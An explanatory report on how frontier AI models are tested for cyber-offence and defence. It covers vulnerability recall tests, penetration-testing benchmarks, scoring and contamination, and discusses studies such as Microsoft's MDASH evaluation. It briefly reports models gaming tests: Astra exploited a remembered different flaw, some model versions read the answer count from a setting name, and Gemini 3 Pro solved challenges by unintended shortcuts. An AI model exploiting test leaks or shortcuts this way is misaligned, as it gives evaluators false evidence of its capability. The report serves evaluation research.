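# Cyber-offence and cyber-defence evaluations for frontier AI models: recall tests on past vulnerabilities and penetration-testing benchmarks

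## What cyber evaluations of AI models measure

Cyber evaluations test how well an AI model can find, exploit and repair vulnerabilities in software and computer networks. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone break a security rule, for instance by reading another customer's records. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and government institutes, universities and security firms run their own. Two kinds of test appear repeatedly in published results. In a recall test, such as the one Microsoft built from confirmed past vulnerabilities, evaluators give a system old code and count how many of the known flaws it finds. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an application or network to find its weaknesses. In a penetration-testing benchmark, evaluators have an agent (a model that can issue commands and act on the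 results) attempt such a break-in, and record how far it gets.

### One flaw, from code to patch

Suppose a programmer writes a library that opens image files. One function copies the image's title into a 256-byte space without checking the title's length, so a longer title overwrites neighbouring memory. Other programmers build the library into their applications, and nobody notices the flaw for years.

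Then someone finds the flaw, perhaps by reading the code or by feeding the library millions of malformed files until one crashes it. The flaw is now a zero-day, which is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the maintainer does not know about it. The file that causes the crash is a proof of concept. It shows only that the vulnerability is real. To gain anything from the flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which here is an image whose overlong title overwrites memory so that the machine runs the attacker's instructions. Writing the exploit can be harder than finding the flaw, because modern operating systems have defences against this technique.

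An honest finder reports the flaw to the maintainer, who writes a patch. The flaw also gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. From then on it is a known vulnerability, or n-day. It can still be exploited, because anyone can compare the code before and after the patch to see what was wrong, and many machines will keep running the old version.

Evaluators have some kind of test for each stage of this life.

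| Stage | Kind of test | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Secure-coding test | The model's own code is free of the flaw |
| Discovery | Recall test on a pre-patch snapshot (the code as it stood just before the fix) | A report matches the confirmed flaw |
| Proof of concept | Reproduction test | The model's input triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program |
| Exploit | Exploitation task, or capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle with a hidden string to recover | The agent gains control, or recovers the string |
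| Disclosure | Expert review of the system's reports | A maintainer could act on the report |
| Patch | Repair test | The attack fails and the program still works |
| Unpatched machines in use | Penetration-testing benchmark, or cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks and defence) | The agent reaches a goal inside the application or network |

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the known vulnerabilities in a snapshot of code (the ground truth) that a system finds. Precision is the share of the system's reports that are real vulnerabilities. For example, a system might file 20 reports on code with 10 known vulnerabilities. If 8 of the reports each match a different known vulnerability, recall is 8/10, or 80%. If the other 12 reports are all mistaken, precision is 8/20, or 40%.

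A report that matches nothing on the list may be a false alarm, or it may describe a flaw that nobody had recorded. Only human review or a working proof of concept can show which. If 3 of the 12 unmatched reports turn out to be real, precision rises to 11/20, or 55%, while recall stays at 80% because the list has not changed. Recall alone is also easy to inflate, since a system that flagged every line of the code would find all 10 flaws and be useless.

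Evaluators score penetration tests by the number of steps an agent completes, or by the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt (pass@1) or in at least one of k attempts (pass@k). Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts.

### Why attackers and defenders need the same skill

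Attackers and defenders do the same work to find the flaw in the image library. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a model that can identify a vulnerability is equally useful to an attacker who wants to exploit it and a defender who wants to patch it first. The technical report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

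Attack and defence differ once a vulnerability has been discovered. An attacker needs only one way in, and usually needs to stay hidden afterwards. A defender wants to find every flaw, has to fix each one without breaking the program, and loses staff time to false alarms. A system with 20% recall could therefore be a disappointing auditing tool but still a dangerous weapon, if it finds one serious flaw. Tests of discovery can't distinguish between the two uses, so developers try to control who can use the systems. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* (July 2026) describes a small model tuned for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Google called the technology dual-use and restricted access to the model.

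### The question behind the test

Evaluators run these tests for different reasons, which should shape the design. To find out whether a model could do harm, they need to test it at its most capable, with good tools, many attempts and none of the safeguards (refusals, classifiers and monitoring) that restrict misuse of a released model. A real attacker would make that effort, so a low score from a less thorough test is weak evidence that the model is harmless. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test before adding safeguards, again afterwards to measure how much capability the safeguards suppress, and once more close to release.

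A company assessing whether a product will help its defenders has nearly opposite needs and should test the product as sold, on code like its own, measuring precision and cost as carefully as recall. To rank models, evaluators have to keep everything else the same, and the Forum concedes that developers' set-ups vary too much for their results to be compared easily. The Forum's member firms hold that a single evaluation will rarely be enough to determine whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, the level of capability at which a developer has undertaken to add protections.

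A score produced for one of these purposes is a poor guide for another. A score of 80% that a developer obtained with safeguards off and fifty attempts per task helps in assessing how dangerous the model is, but is nearly useless to a customer.

### Testing a model and testing a system

A language model by itself only produces text. It needs a harness to audit or attack anything. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, instructions, memory and repeated attempts, so any score for an agent measures the model and harness together.

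The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent two weeks improving the harness for one leading model, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Staff rewrote the model's instructions and gave it better access to tools, and its score on their cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points with no change to the model itself. To reach a 25% success rate, the best harness needed only about 13% of the token budget (the limit on how much text a model may read and write during one attempt) that an unoptimised one used. Results also vary with the time allowed and the user's expertise, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

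A system's result can easily be mistaken for a result about the model inside it. Google DeepMind (2026) tested 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model with restricted access, inside CodeMender, its agent for finding and repairing flaws. CodeMender could call the model up to five times before producing one final report. With this set-up, it performed competitively with much larger models on CyberGym, a public benchmark that uses known vulnerabilities in real software. The larger models' scores came from their developers, who chose their own set-ups. The result supports the claim that a cheap model called several times can match an expensive one, which is what a buyer wants to know, but it does not establish that the small model is as capable per call.

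### Who runs the tests

Developers publish results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 arranged its cyber suite by type of puzzle. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' testing by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists 15 web puzzles, 22 in cryptography, 9 in exploitation, 8 in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and 4 in networking. The rest of the suite consisted of three simulated networks and 39 challenges from Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles. Another suite in the same comparison combined CTF puzzles with five cyber-range scenarios of light-to-medium difficulty and an assessment by an outside firm, Pattern Labs.

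The British government has published the most detailed trend data of any government discussed here. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by the time of its trends report. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. University researchers built several of the public benchmarks, including Cybench at Stanford and CyberGym at Berkeley.

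Security firms supply challenges, simulated networks and scoring methods. The most prominent is Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs. Its *A Frontier Fortnight* reports that Anthropic used the firm's SOLVE scoring framework for Claude Opus 4.5 and that OpenAI has cited its network simulations. Irregular is an outside tester but hardly independent, since it also describes itself there as a trusted partner in several model releases.

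### From question sets to real code and networks

Early tests for language models included sets of multiple-choice questions about security, such as SecQA (2023) and CyberMetric (2024). These are quick to mark and easy to repeat on the next model. But a model can explain what a memory overflow is without being able to exploit one, and its training data may have included the questions or similar ones.

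Capture-the-flag (CTF) benchmarks such as InterCode-CTF (2023) and Cybench (2024) require an agent to recover a hidden string by acting in a working environment, so success is unambiguous. However, many of the puzzles come from public competitions whose players have posted solutions online, and the agent is told from the start that there is something to find. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) raises the further objection that a typical puzzle has a single machine or a handful of targets, whereas a company's network may have hundreds or thousands. Attackers spend much of their effort deciding which of them matter.

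Evaluators have responded to these complaints by using simulated networks and real software. Cyber ranges provide the networks, though the Frontier Model Forum points out that they usually lack defenders who might notice the intruder. CyberGym and CVE-Bench, both from 2025, draw on vulnerabilities that people had found in real programs. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, entrants built autonomous systems to find and fix flaws in real open-source projects.

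Evaluators also use two methods that rely on people rather than automated tests. In red-team exercises, security experts probe a model by hand and follow up anything alarming. In controlled trials, also called uplift studies, researchers compare people who have a model's help with people who have only a search engine or other existing tools. These trials most directly test whether a model makes a novice dangerous, but they cannot be rerun automatically for every new release.

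### Fifty challenges along the attack chain

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that existing tests focused heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected other parts of an attack, such as reconnaissance, evading detection and maintaining access. They started instead from the attack chain, the defence company Lockheed Martin's seven-stage model of an intrusion: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious tool), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (controlling the compromised system remotely) and actions on objectives, such as theft.

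The team examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack, from phishing to zero-day exploits. For each type, they used incident records and expert interviews to estimate which stages require the most time, money and skill. A model that removes one of these stages opens the attack to people who lacked the resources to carry it out. Making an already easy stage easier changes little.

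They then took 50 challenges aimed at those bottlenecks from Pattern Labs' unpublished library. Using unpublished challenges reduced the risk of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data or the material it can look up contains a test's answers or close hints to them. Some challenges required the agent to find and exploit a flaw in one service, some to work without setting off detection software, and some to reach a goal across a simulated network. The agent had 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn.

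In the first version of the paper, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges. A revision in April 2025 gives 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. The later count is better because the first version's totals left out a hard challenge that was in its list of successes. The model did best at avoiding detection (40%) and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities (6.25%), but each group had so few challenges that one more success would noticeably change these percentages. It made errors in command syntax and kept returning to generic strategies. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

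That judgement was soon out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives new results for the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two by unintended shortcuts. Some of the increase from 1 to 11 may be due to the test conditions. The newer agent could search the web and run Python scripts, and evaluators gave it between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, counting the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Even so, the set was close to saturation, the point at which the best systems solve nearly all of a test and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 harder challenges, each requiring the agent to carry out a multi-stage attack from beginning to end. It completed none of them, but this result predates every model released in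 2026.

AISI's figures show the same trend across different tasks and many developers' models. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of tasks at the level of an apprentice with under a year's experience. By 2025, they completed half of them, and that year AISI saw a model complete an expert-level task for the first time. It also estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. The tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, and AISI cautions that they cover only part of what a real attack requires.

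By July 2026 the hardest tests had moved to production software. Google's Big Sleep team built an evaluation from critical, well-hidden flaws in code such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. Google DeepMind also ran 3.5 Flash Cyber in the pipeline that scans new changes to Chrome, testing it on vulnerabilities that Google had not disclosed. The answers were therefore not in the model's training data, but only people with access to those vulnerabilities can repeat the Chrome test.

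## Building a recall test from confirmed past vulnerabilities

To build and run a recall test, evaluators collect confirmed vulnerabilities, restore the code as it was before each patch, remove hints, run the system, and count how many of the vulnerabilities its reports match. Each step involves choices that raise or lower the score, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which choices the evaluators made.

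### From ledger to score

The evaluator starts with a list of confirmed vulnerabilities. A software company can use its own records of reported flaws, while outsiders depend mostly on public CVE entries. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) used 95 CVEs that the security firm AISLE credits to its own AI analyser. AISLE's public list had 287 entries by July 2026. The team chose eight open-source projects with at least five entries each and excluded any case it could not verify in the chosen version of the code. Such exclusions make the scoring more reliable, but they may also remove some of the most intricate flaws.

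The evaluator next restores the code to a snapshot from before the patch. With a separate snapshot for each flaw, the evaluator tests the exact code an attacker would have faced just before the fix, but has to prepare as many versions as there are flaws. Simecek and colleagues instead found one version of each project that contained all its selected flaws, so anyone repeating the test needs only eight copies of code.

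Snapshots with several flaws also let evaluators test how thoroughly an agent searches. *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), from the security firm depthfirst, describes a benchmark of 253 audits containing 910 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The average audit has 3.6 flaws, so an agent that stops after finding one flaw per audit would find just over a quarter of the total.

Old code can come with hints about the flaw, such as a project history that includes the later fix, or notes and test files that name the flaw. depthfirst supplies no history beyond the snapshot, removes references to the patch and disables network access. It also ran leading models on every example and discarded any example where an agent cited a CVE number or identified the flaw without opening the file that contained it. This check catches only obvious memorisation, since a model that remembers a flaw would still pass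 if it opened the file first and didn't cite the CVE number.

Evaluators must then decide how much code to give the system. In dfbench, the median repository (a project's store of code) has 2,169 files, and the agent has to work out where to look. Simecek and colleagues point the system to between one and seven files for each flaw, including the main vulnerable one, with a median total of 911 lines, which they acknowledge is substantial help. Their 68% result, discussed below, therefore measures recall when the system is told roughly where to look.

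An older experiment gives some idea of how much the amount of code matters. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs when Heelan supplied about 3,300 lines of relevant code, and in 1 of 100 when he supplied about 12,000 lines.

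A recall figure also means little unless the evaluator states how many passes went into it, because repeated passes find more vulnerabilities. Simecek and colleagues ran each of ten small, cheap models four times. On average, a single pass found 68% of the CVEs that the same model found over four passes, and the extra three passes added between 12 and 20 CVEs per model. One pass from each of the four best models would find 68 of the 95 CVEs on average, slightly more than the 65 from four passes of the best model.

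After the system produces its reports, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding which of them match the ledger. Three kinds of rule are common, and each can produce both false matches and missed matches.

| A report matches if it gives | How the rule can credit a miss | How the rule can reject a real find |
|---|---|---|
| The right location and type of flaw | The report describes a different flaw in the same place | The report uses another valid label, or points to where the damage appears rather than where the mistake lies |
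| The right root cause | A lenient judge accepts a vague description | The judge misreads a correct but unusual explanation |
| A working proof of concept | The input triggers some other flaw | The system understands the flaw but cannot build the input |

*In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time* (Sinanan-Singh, 2026) matched reports to known flaws by location and type. The study, done for the data company Appen, tested 21 models on 141 flaws that experts had annotated in 41 web applications. A report had to name the right file and, where these applied, the right function and endpoint (the address that receives a web request). It also had to name the right family of flaw, such as SQL injection. Appen did not require the exact category number, because two competent reviewers can put the same flaw in different categories. Requiring it would have lowered a model's combined score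 for precision and recall by up to 12 percentage points.

HoF-Bench has a stricter rule based on root cause. A report must identify the same code path, underlying mistake, attacker-controlled condition and security impact as the confirmed vulnerability. A larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, judges the reports without knowing which model wrote them, but no human has audited its verdicts. It also comes from the same developer as the best-scoring model, GPT-5.6 luna, and Simecek and colleagues concede that it may favour reports written in the style of its own model family.

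Evaluators still have to decide what a working proof must trigger, even though requiring one seems to leave less room for judgement. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) reports three CyberGym scores for one Microsoft system: 96% if any crash counted, 90.4% if at least one of its inputs had to trigger the known flaw, and 86.3% if it had to choose a single input.

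The counting itself is simple: each flaw on the ledger counts once, however many reports match it.

### Microsoft's test of MDASH

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* reported a recall test on two components of Windows. The system, code-named MDASH, is a harness that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. It works in five stages:

1. **Prepare.** MDASH indexes the code and studies past changes to map where hostile input could enter.
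2. **Scan.** Auditor agents examine likely paths through the code and write up suspected flaws with their evidence.
3. **Validate.** Debater agents argue for and against each suspicion, including whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw.
4. **Dedupe.** MDASH merges reports that describe the same flaw.
5. **Prove.** Where the type of flaw allows, MDASH builds an input to trigger it and runs the input.

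The ledger came from the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products. It contained 28 confirmed cases from five years in clfs.sys, the driver for a Windows logging service called the Common Log File System (CLFS). MDASH found 96% of them in snapshots of the code taken before the patches. It also found all 7 cases from five years in tcpip.sys, which handles internet traffic.

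Microsoft attributes part of the CLFS result to a plugin that its engineers wrote for the prove stage. To trigger a flaw in this driver, an attacker typically needs a log file that is valid enough for Windows to process but still triggers the flaw. The plugin contains expert knowledge of how these files store data, which checks Windows makes on them and how the driver's internal state changes as it reads them. MDASH can use this knowledge to build a log file that triggers a suspected flaw. The 96% therefore reflects the combined performance of the models, the harness and specialist knowledge of one driver. A customer who ran MDASH on an unfamiliar codebase without such a plugin could not expect the same result.

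Microsoft does not say what counted as a match in the historical cases. The 96% result would be much more impressive if every match required a working proof than if naming the right function was enough. Microsoft also does not say how many false reports MDASH produced on these snapshots. Its claim of zero false positives comes from a different test, on a private sample driver with 21 planted flaws. The team also designed its agents by studying past CVEs and their patches, which could have included some of the test cases.

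Microsoft describes the historical figures as retrospective results on internal code with a limited number of cases. In its view, they show that MDASH would have been useful had it existed at the time, but do not by themselves predict that it will find future flaws in CLFS at the same rate. As evidence about new flaws, the company cites 16 vulnerabilities that its engineers had found with MDASH in Windows networking and authentication code. These show that MDASH can discover previously unrecorded flaws, but recall cannot be calculated from them because nobody knows how many other flaws it missed.

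### What 28 cases can support

Microsoft published percentages rather than counts, but a score of 96% on 28 cases means that MDASH found 27 and missed one. A second miss would have lowered the score by 3.6 percentage points, to 93%.

With so few cases, luck could account for a good part of the result, and a confidence interval shows how much. The simplest formula takes the observed share, p, and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. It works badly for small samples when the share is near 100%. For 27 of 28, it gives an upper limit of 103%. For 7 of 7, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, which wrongly implies that the system is certain never to fail.

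The Wilson interval avoids both problems. Its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For clfs.sys, p is 27/28, or 0.964, and n is 28. The centre of the interval works out at 0.908 and the margin on each side at 0.085, so the interval runs from about 82% to 99%. When a system finds every case, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). For tcpip.sys that is 7/(7 + 3.84), or about 65%, and the upper limit is 100%.

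The perfect score on tcpip.sys is therefore weaker evidence of high recall than the imperfect score on clfs.sys. The two intervals overlap heavily, so the figures are not evidence that MDASH is better at one component than the other.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. The calculation treats the cases as independent draws from a larger population of similar flaws, but 28 flaws in one driver may include several versions of the same mistake, and a system that finds one version will probably find the rest. The intervals also leave out the variation between runs that Simecek and colleagues measured. Their best result, 65 of 95 CVEs, has a Wilson interval of about 59% to 77%, so a ledger more than three times as long still leaves a range of 18 percentage points.

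### Flaws missing from the ledger

A longer ledger would narrow the interval, but it would still contain only flaws that somebody found. Suppose clfs.sys had contained 50 flaws during those five years, of which people had found the 28 on the ledger. If MDASH could find 27 of those 28 but only 5 of the other 22, the test would still produce 96%, while its recall on all flaws would be 32/50, or 64%.

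Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many animals they have not seen, and they use a method called capture-recapture. Geer (2015) proposed it for software and explained it with frogs. A biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, bands them and releases them. A week later, the biologist catches 62 frogs, 6 of which have bands. About a tenth of the second catch is banded, so the 41 banded frogs should be about a tenth of the frogs in the pond. The estimate is 41 × 62/6, or about 424 frogs. A correction for small samples reduces it to 377.

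In a recall test, the ledger is the first catch and the system's reports are the second. Suppose the ledger lists 30 flaws, and the system reports 40 that reviewers confirm as real, 20 of which are on the ledger. The system's recall on the ledger is 20/30, or 67%. If it is equally good at finding flaws outside the ledger, its 40 finds should also be 67% of all the flaws, which gives an estimated total of 30 × 40/20, or 60. The ledger and the system's reports together contain 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain to be found.

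That estimate assumes independence, meaning that the system is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not it is on the ledger. This is rarely true of software, because the same flaws tend to be easy for everyone to find. Suppose the program also contains 40 flaws so obscure that neither people nor the system could find them. All three counts stay the same, and so does the estimate of 60, but the program now has 100 flaws, and the system has found 40% of them rather than 67%.

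Models make the problem worse to the extent that they have learned from published accounts of flaws that people found, which tends to steer them towards similar flaws. If a system instead specialises in flaws that people overlook, the overlap will be small and the estimate will be too high.

Even mild dependence between samples can distort the estimate. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulates three samples of a population. The second sample caught 60% of the individuals that the first had caught and 50% of the rest. Together, the three samples caught 87.5% of the population, but the method, which assumed that the first two were independent, estimated that they had caught 95.4%.

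Security testers also have to decide when two finds are the same vulnerability, which is harder than recognising a marked animal. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs) partly because two inputs that crash a program may or may not expose the same vulnerability. It also objects that fuzzing results are not statistically independent. Matching is also difficult for reports from AI systems, and a loose matching rule would overstate the overlap between sets of finds and make the estimated number of vulnerabilities too low.

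A company can run a cleaner experiment on its own code. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which one team reviews the code and leaves the flaws it finds unfixed, and a second team then searches without knowing what the first found. Testers can also plant flaws and see how many the searchers find. Keeping the teams apart stops them copying each other, but both will still find the shallow flaws more easily. Despite these weaknesses, interest in the method has revived. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* applies Geer's frog calculation to estimate how many flaws remain in a codebase now that AI has made searching take much less effort. The estimate is most useful as a warning, since it understates the number of flaws left when the teams' finds overlap mainly because those flaws are easy to find.

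### What false reports cost

Heelan's post also gives counts of false reports, which many recall tests leave out. In the 100 runs on 3,300 lines, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times, and produced 28 false reports. These add up to 102, so either some runs contained more than one report or one of the counts is slightly wrong. There were about 3.5 false reports for every correct one, even though Heelan told the model which type of flaw to look for and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

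Repeating the search raises both the chance of finding the flaw and the number of false reports. At 8% per run, someone who did not know about the flaw would need 28 independent runs for a 90% chance of finding it. Those runs would also produce about 8 false reports.

On the larger body of code, Heelan estimated that o3 produced about one useful report for every 50 useless ones. However, one report that did not match the known flaw described a second use-after-free in the same server, which he had not known about and which became CVE-2025-37899. A scoring script that compared o3's reports only with the original flaw would have marked that report as a false alarm.

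The time a team spends on triage (sorting real reports from false ones) depends on precision. For each real flaw, the team reads (1 − precision)/precision false reports. Sinanan-Singh assumes that a developer spends an hour on each. At that rate, false reports take 15 minutes per real flaw at 80% precision, 4 hours at 20%, and 50 hours at Heelan's ratio of 1 to 50. A system that found 27 of 28 flaws at 20% precision would produce 135 reports, and its users would spend 108 hours on the false ones, nearly three working weeks for one person.

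The false-positive rate depends heavily on the harness. CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model* reports that similar models produced nearly 80% false positives in a generic workflow and about 20% in the firm's own, which checks whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tries to reproduce it. By the arithmetic above, that would cut the wasted time per real flaw from 4 hours to 15 minutes. CrowdStrike sells its workflow, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

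Results from 2026 are also far better than Heelan's. According to Resilient Cyber's *the receipts are in*, a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced 23,019 findings. Independent security firms had assessed 1,752 of them, fewer than 8%, and confirmed 90.6% of those, which is about one false report for every ten real ones. The remaining findings may be less reliable if the firms started with the most promising.

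Sinanan-Singh nevertheless argues that recall should be the main measure, because a missed injection flaw can lead to a breach while a false alarm wastes an hour. The comparison is fair for one miss and one false alarm, but the hours add up quickly in her own data. Mistral Medium 3.5 found 57.5% of the flaws and filed 586 reports, of which up to 474 were false, or about 12 weeks' work at an hour each.

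None of the top five models by recall was among the top five by F1, a score that combines recall and precision. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest recall, 62.4%, but came eighth on F1. Some of the unmatched reports may describe real flaws that the annotators missed, and Appen was still checking them when it published the results.

Large numbers of false reports can also lower recall in practice, because people stop reading carefully. Some of o3's reports on the original ksmbd flaw contained a better fix than the one Heelan had proposed. He doubted he would have read them all closely enough to notice, given how many were wrong.

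Filtering out false reports can also discard real flaws. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* examines 52 CyberGym tasks that a later version of MDASH failed. The scan stage missed the intended flaw in only 8 of them, the validate stage wrongly rejected it as a false alarm in 10, and the prove stage could not build a working proof in the other 34. In one of the rejected cases, the auditor had correctly spotted a use-after-free but described it hypothetically, as a risk if some clean-up code released the memory. The debaters found no path by which that could happen and threw the report out.

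Precision is harder to measure than recall, because the evaluator has to know that an unmatched report is wrong. depthfirst estimates it on 27 of its audits, counting only reports about the file that contains the known flaw. These audits cover projects with at least 10,000 GitHub stars (a measure of popularity) where nobody reported another flaw in that file in the nine months after the fix. The reasoning is that many people look for more flaws near a published one, so if nobody reports another in a popular project, the file probably has no others.

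To support this, depthfirst collected 11,965 past vulnerabilities and found 425 cases in which someone later reported a second flaw that had been in the same file all along. Let π be the share of such files that contain a second flaw, and d the share in which someone reports it during the quiet period. Among the files with no such report, the share that still contain a second flaw is (π − d)/(1 − d).

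Nobody can observe π, so the formula needs an assumed value, and depthfirst used 10%. With that value and a d of 8%, about 2% of quiet files would still hide a flaw. If π were 30%, about 24% would. depthfirst notes that risk falls faster in popular projects whatever value it assumes. This is a reason to prefer files from popular projects, but it doesn't show that those files are free of flaws. AISLE's analyser found flaws in OpenSSL and curl after years of expert review, which suggests that quiet, popular code can still hide many flaws.

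Support for depthfirst is stronger because its researchers checked every unmatched report in the first few runs and found that correcting the labels changed precision by less than 5%. A stronger model might still lose credit for reporting a real flaw that no earlier agent had raised.

The benchmark showed a clear trade-off between recall and precision. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol searched more thoroughly and had higher recall, but they also reported flaws that required unlikely conditions or did little harm. Gemini 3.6 Flash tended to stop after one or two suspicions and had higher precision. When depthfirst gave agents a list of old flaws and a newer version of the code, longer reasoning made them worse at recognising which flaws were gone, as they kept concluding that something must still be wrong.

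### How the source of the ledger biases the result

Microsoft's 96%, HoF-Bench's 68% and Appen's 62.4% may not measure the same ability, because the lists of flaws behind them came from different kinds of search, and each kind is more likely to find certain flaws.

Microsoft's ledger contains flaws that reached its response centre and that the company confirmed. The company values these cases because they required real fixes and included flaws that attackers had exploited, which makes the ledger a good record of what mattered to defenders. It still leans towards the kinds of flaw that researchers and attackers were looking for and had the tools to find. Microsoft also chose the two components, and readers have no results for others.

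In HoF-Bench, by contrast, an AI system found every flaw. A similar system is likely to find such flaws again, which would raise recall. The scanner in the test also follows the broad design of one that AISLE had released, and every author worked for or with AISLE. Simecek and colleagues acknowledge the conflict of interest and released the data for others to check. Other features of the test lower recall, since the flaws had survived years of human review in mature projects and the scanner used only small, cheap models.

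The choice of projects also has a large effect on recall. In the runs where each model first received a short generated briefing on the code, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. Of the 11 CVEs that no model found in those runs, 9 were in C. The pattern held among flaws of the same broad type, so the mix of vulnerability types does not explain it. Simecek and colleagues speculate that a JavaScript or PHP flaw is often visible within the files supplied, while a C flaw may depend on data that many distant functions have changed. A vendor could therefore, without improving its product, raise its headline recall considerably by including more web applications in the test.

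depthfirst draws on public disclosures across 17 programming languages, a much wider range, and 57% of its flaws require reasoning across at least three parts of a system. Its selection rules introduce a bias of their own, because the firm drops cases that it cannot reproduce cleanly or define unambiguously. It also keeps the scored examples private and includes its own model, dfs-large1, in the comparison. Keeping the examples private makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the selection happens to favour depthfirst's product.

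Simecek and colleagues suggest comparing their selection with the Agentic Vulnerability Coverage Map, Berkeley researchers' daily census of CVEs credited to AI systems from many vendors. This could show whether AISLE's finds are typical of AI discoveries, but not how AI discoveries differ from human ones. To measure that difference, an evaluator could test the same system on two lists of flaws from one project, one found by people and the other by AI systems, using the same scope, number of passes and matching rule.

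## Choosing vulnerabilities the model has not read about

Most of the lists described so far consist of published vulnerabilities, so a model may find a flaw in old code because it has read an explanation of it online. Finding such a flaw is weak evidence that the model could find one nobody has explained.

### Three kinds of leakage

A model's training data may contain the answers to a test on past vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a clear example from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for CVE-2023-6702 but failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to run code of its choice. An old version of a program still contains flaws that were fixed later, so a model that remembers any of them may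 be able to exploit it. OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might be inflated.

Developers also deliberately train models on past flaws. Google uses its vulnerability database and more than ten years of results from OSS-Fuzz, its automated bug-finding service, to help choose training examples for its models, according to Popa and Flynn (2026) in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*. CyberGym also takes its flaws from OSS-Fuzz, but Popa and Flynn do not say whether Google excluded those flaws from the training data for the model it tested on CyberGym.

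An agent may also be able to look up the answer during the test, most obviously through web search or leftover project history. An internet connection that lets it install a missing tool may also let it download the patched program. The current version of ExploitGym, a larger set of exploitation tasks, blocks software installation and keeps the agent offline. Small hints can also help the agent. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because some interim versions of the model worked out how many of the five candidates were correct from the name of a setting on the test machine, which included the phrase "single_true".

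Finally, engineers may tune the harness on the cases they later use to score it. Even if the model has read nothing about those cases, its instructions and tools then contain what the engineers learned from them. Microsoft's engineers studied past CVEs when they built MDASH's agents, but the company does not say whether these included the 28 scored cases in clfs.sys and the 7 in tcpip.sys. The scored cases came from Microsoft's own records, and Suleyman and Gallot count the company's record of real exploits and fixes as part of its "deepest advantage".

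Suppose the engineers had studied 10 of the 28 clfs.sys cases. MDASH missed only one of the 28, so it must have found at least 17 of the other 18, or 94%. The Wilson interval would widen from 82–99% to about 74–99%. If the engineers had studied all 28, the test would provide no evidence about unfamiliar flaws. Microsoft could resolve this uncertainty by listing the CVEs its engineers used, or avoid it by freezing the harness and scoring it only on later cases. Waiting for later cases would be slow, since clfs.sys produced fewer than six a year.

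Engineers can tune a harness to a public benchmark in the same way. In some of MDASH's failures on CyberGym, Microsoft found that the system had written its input in one fuzzing tool's format when the task required another's. Correcting this would raise the CyberGym score without making MDASH better at finding flaws.

### Private code with planted flaws

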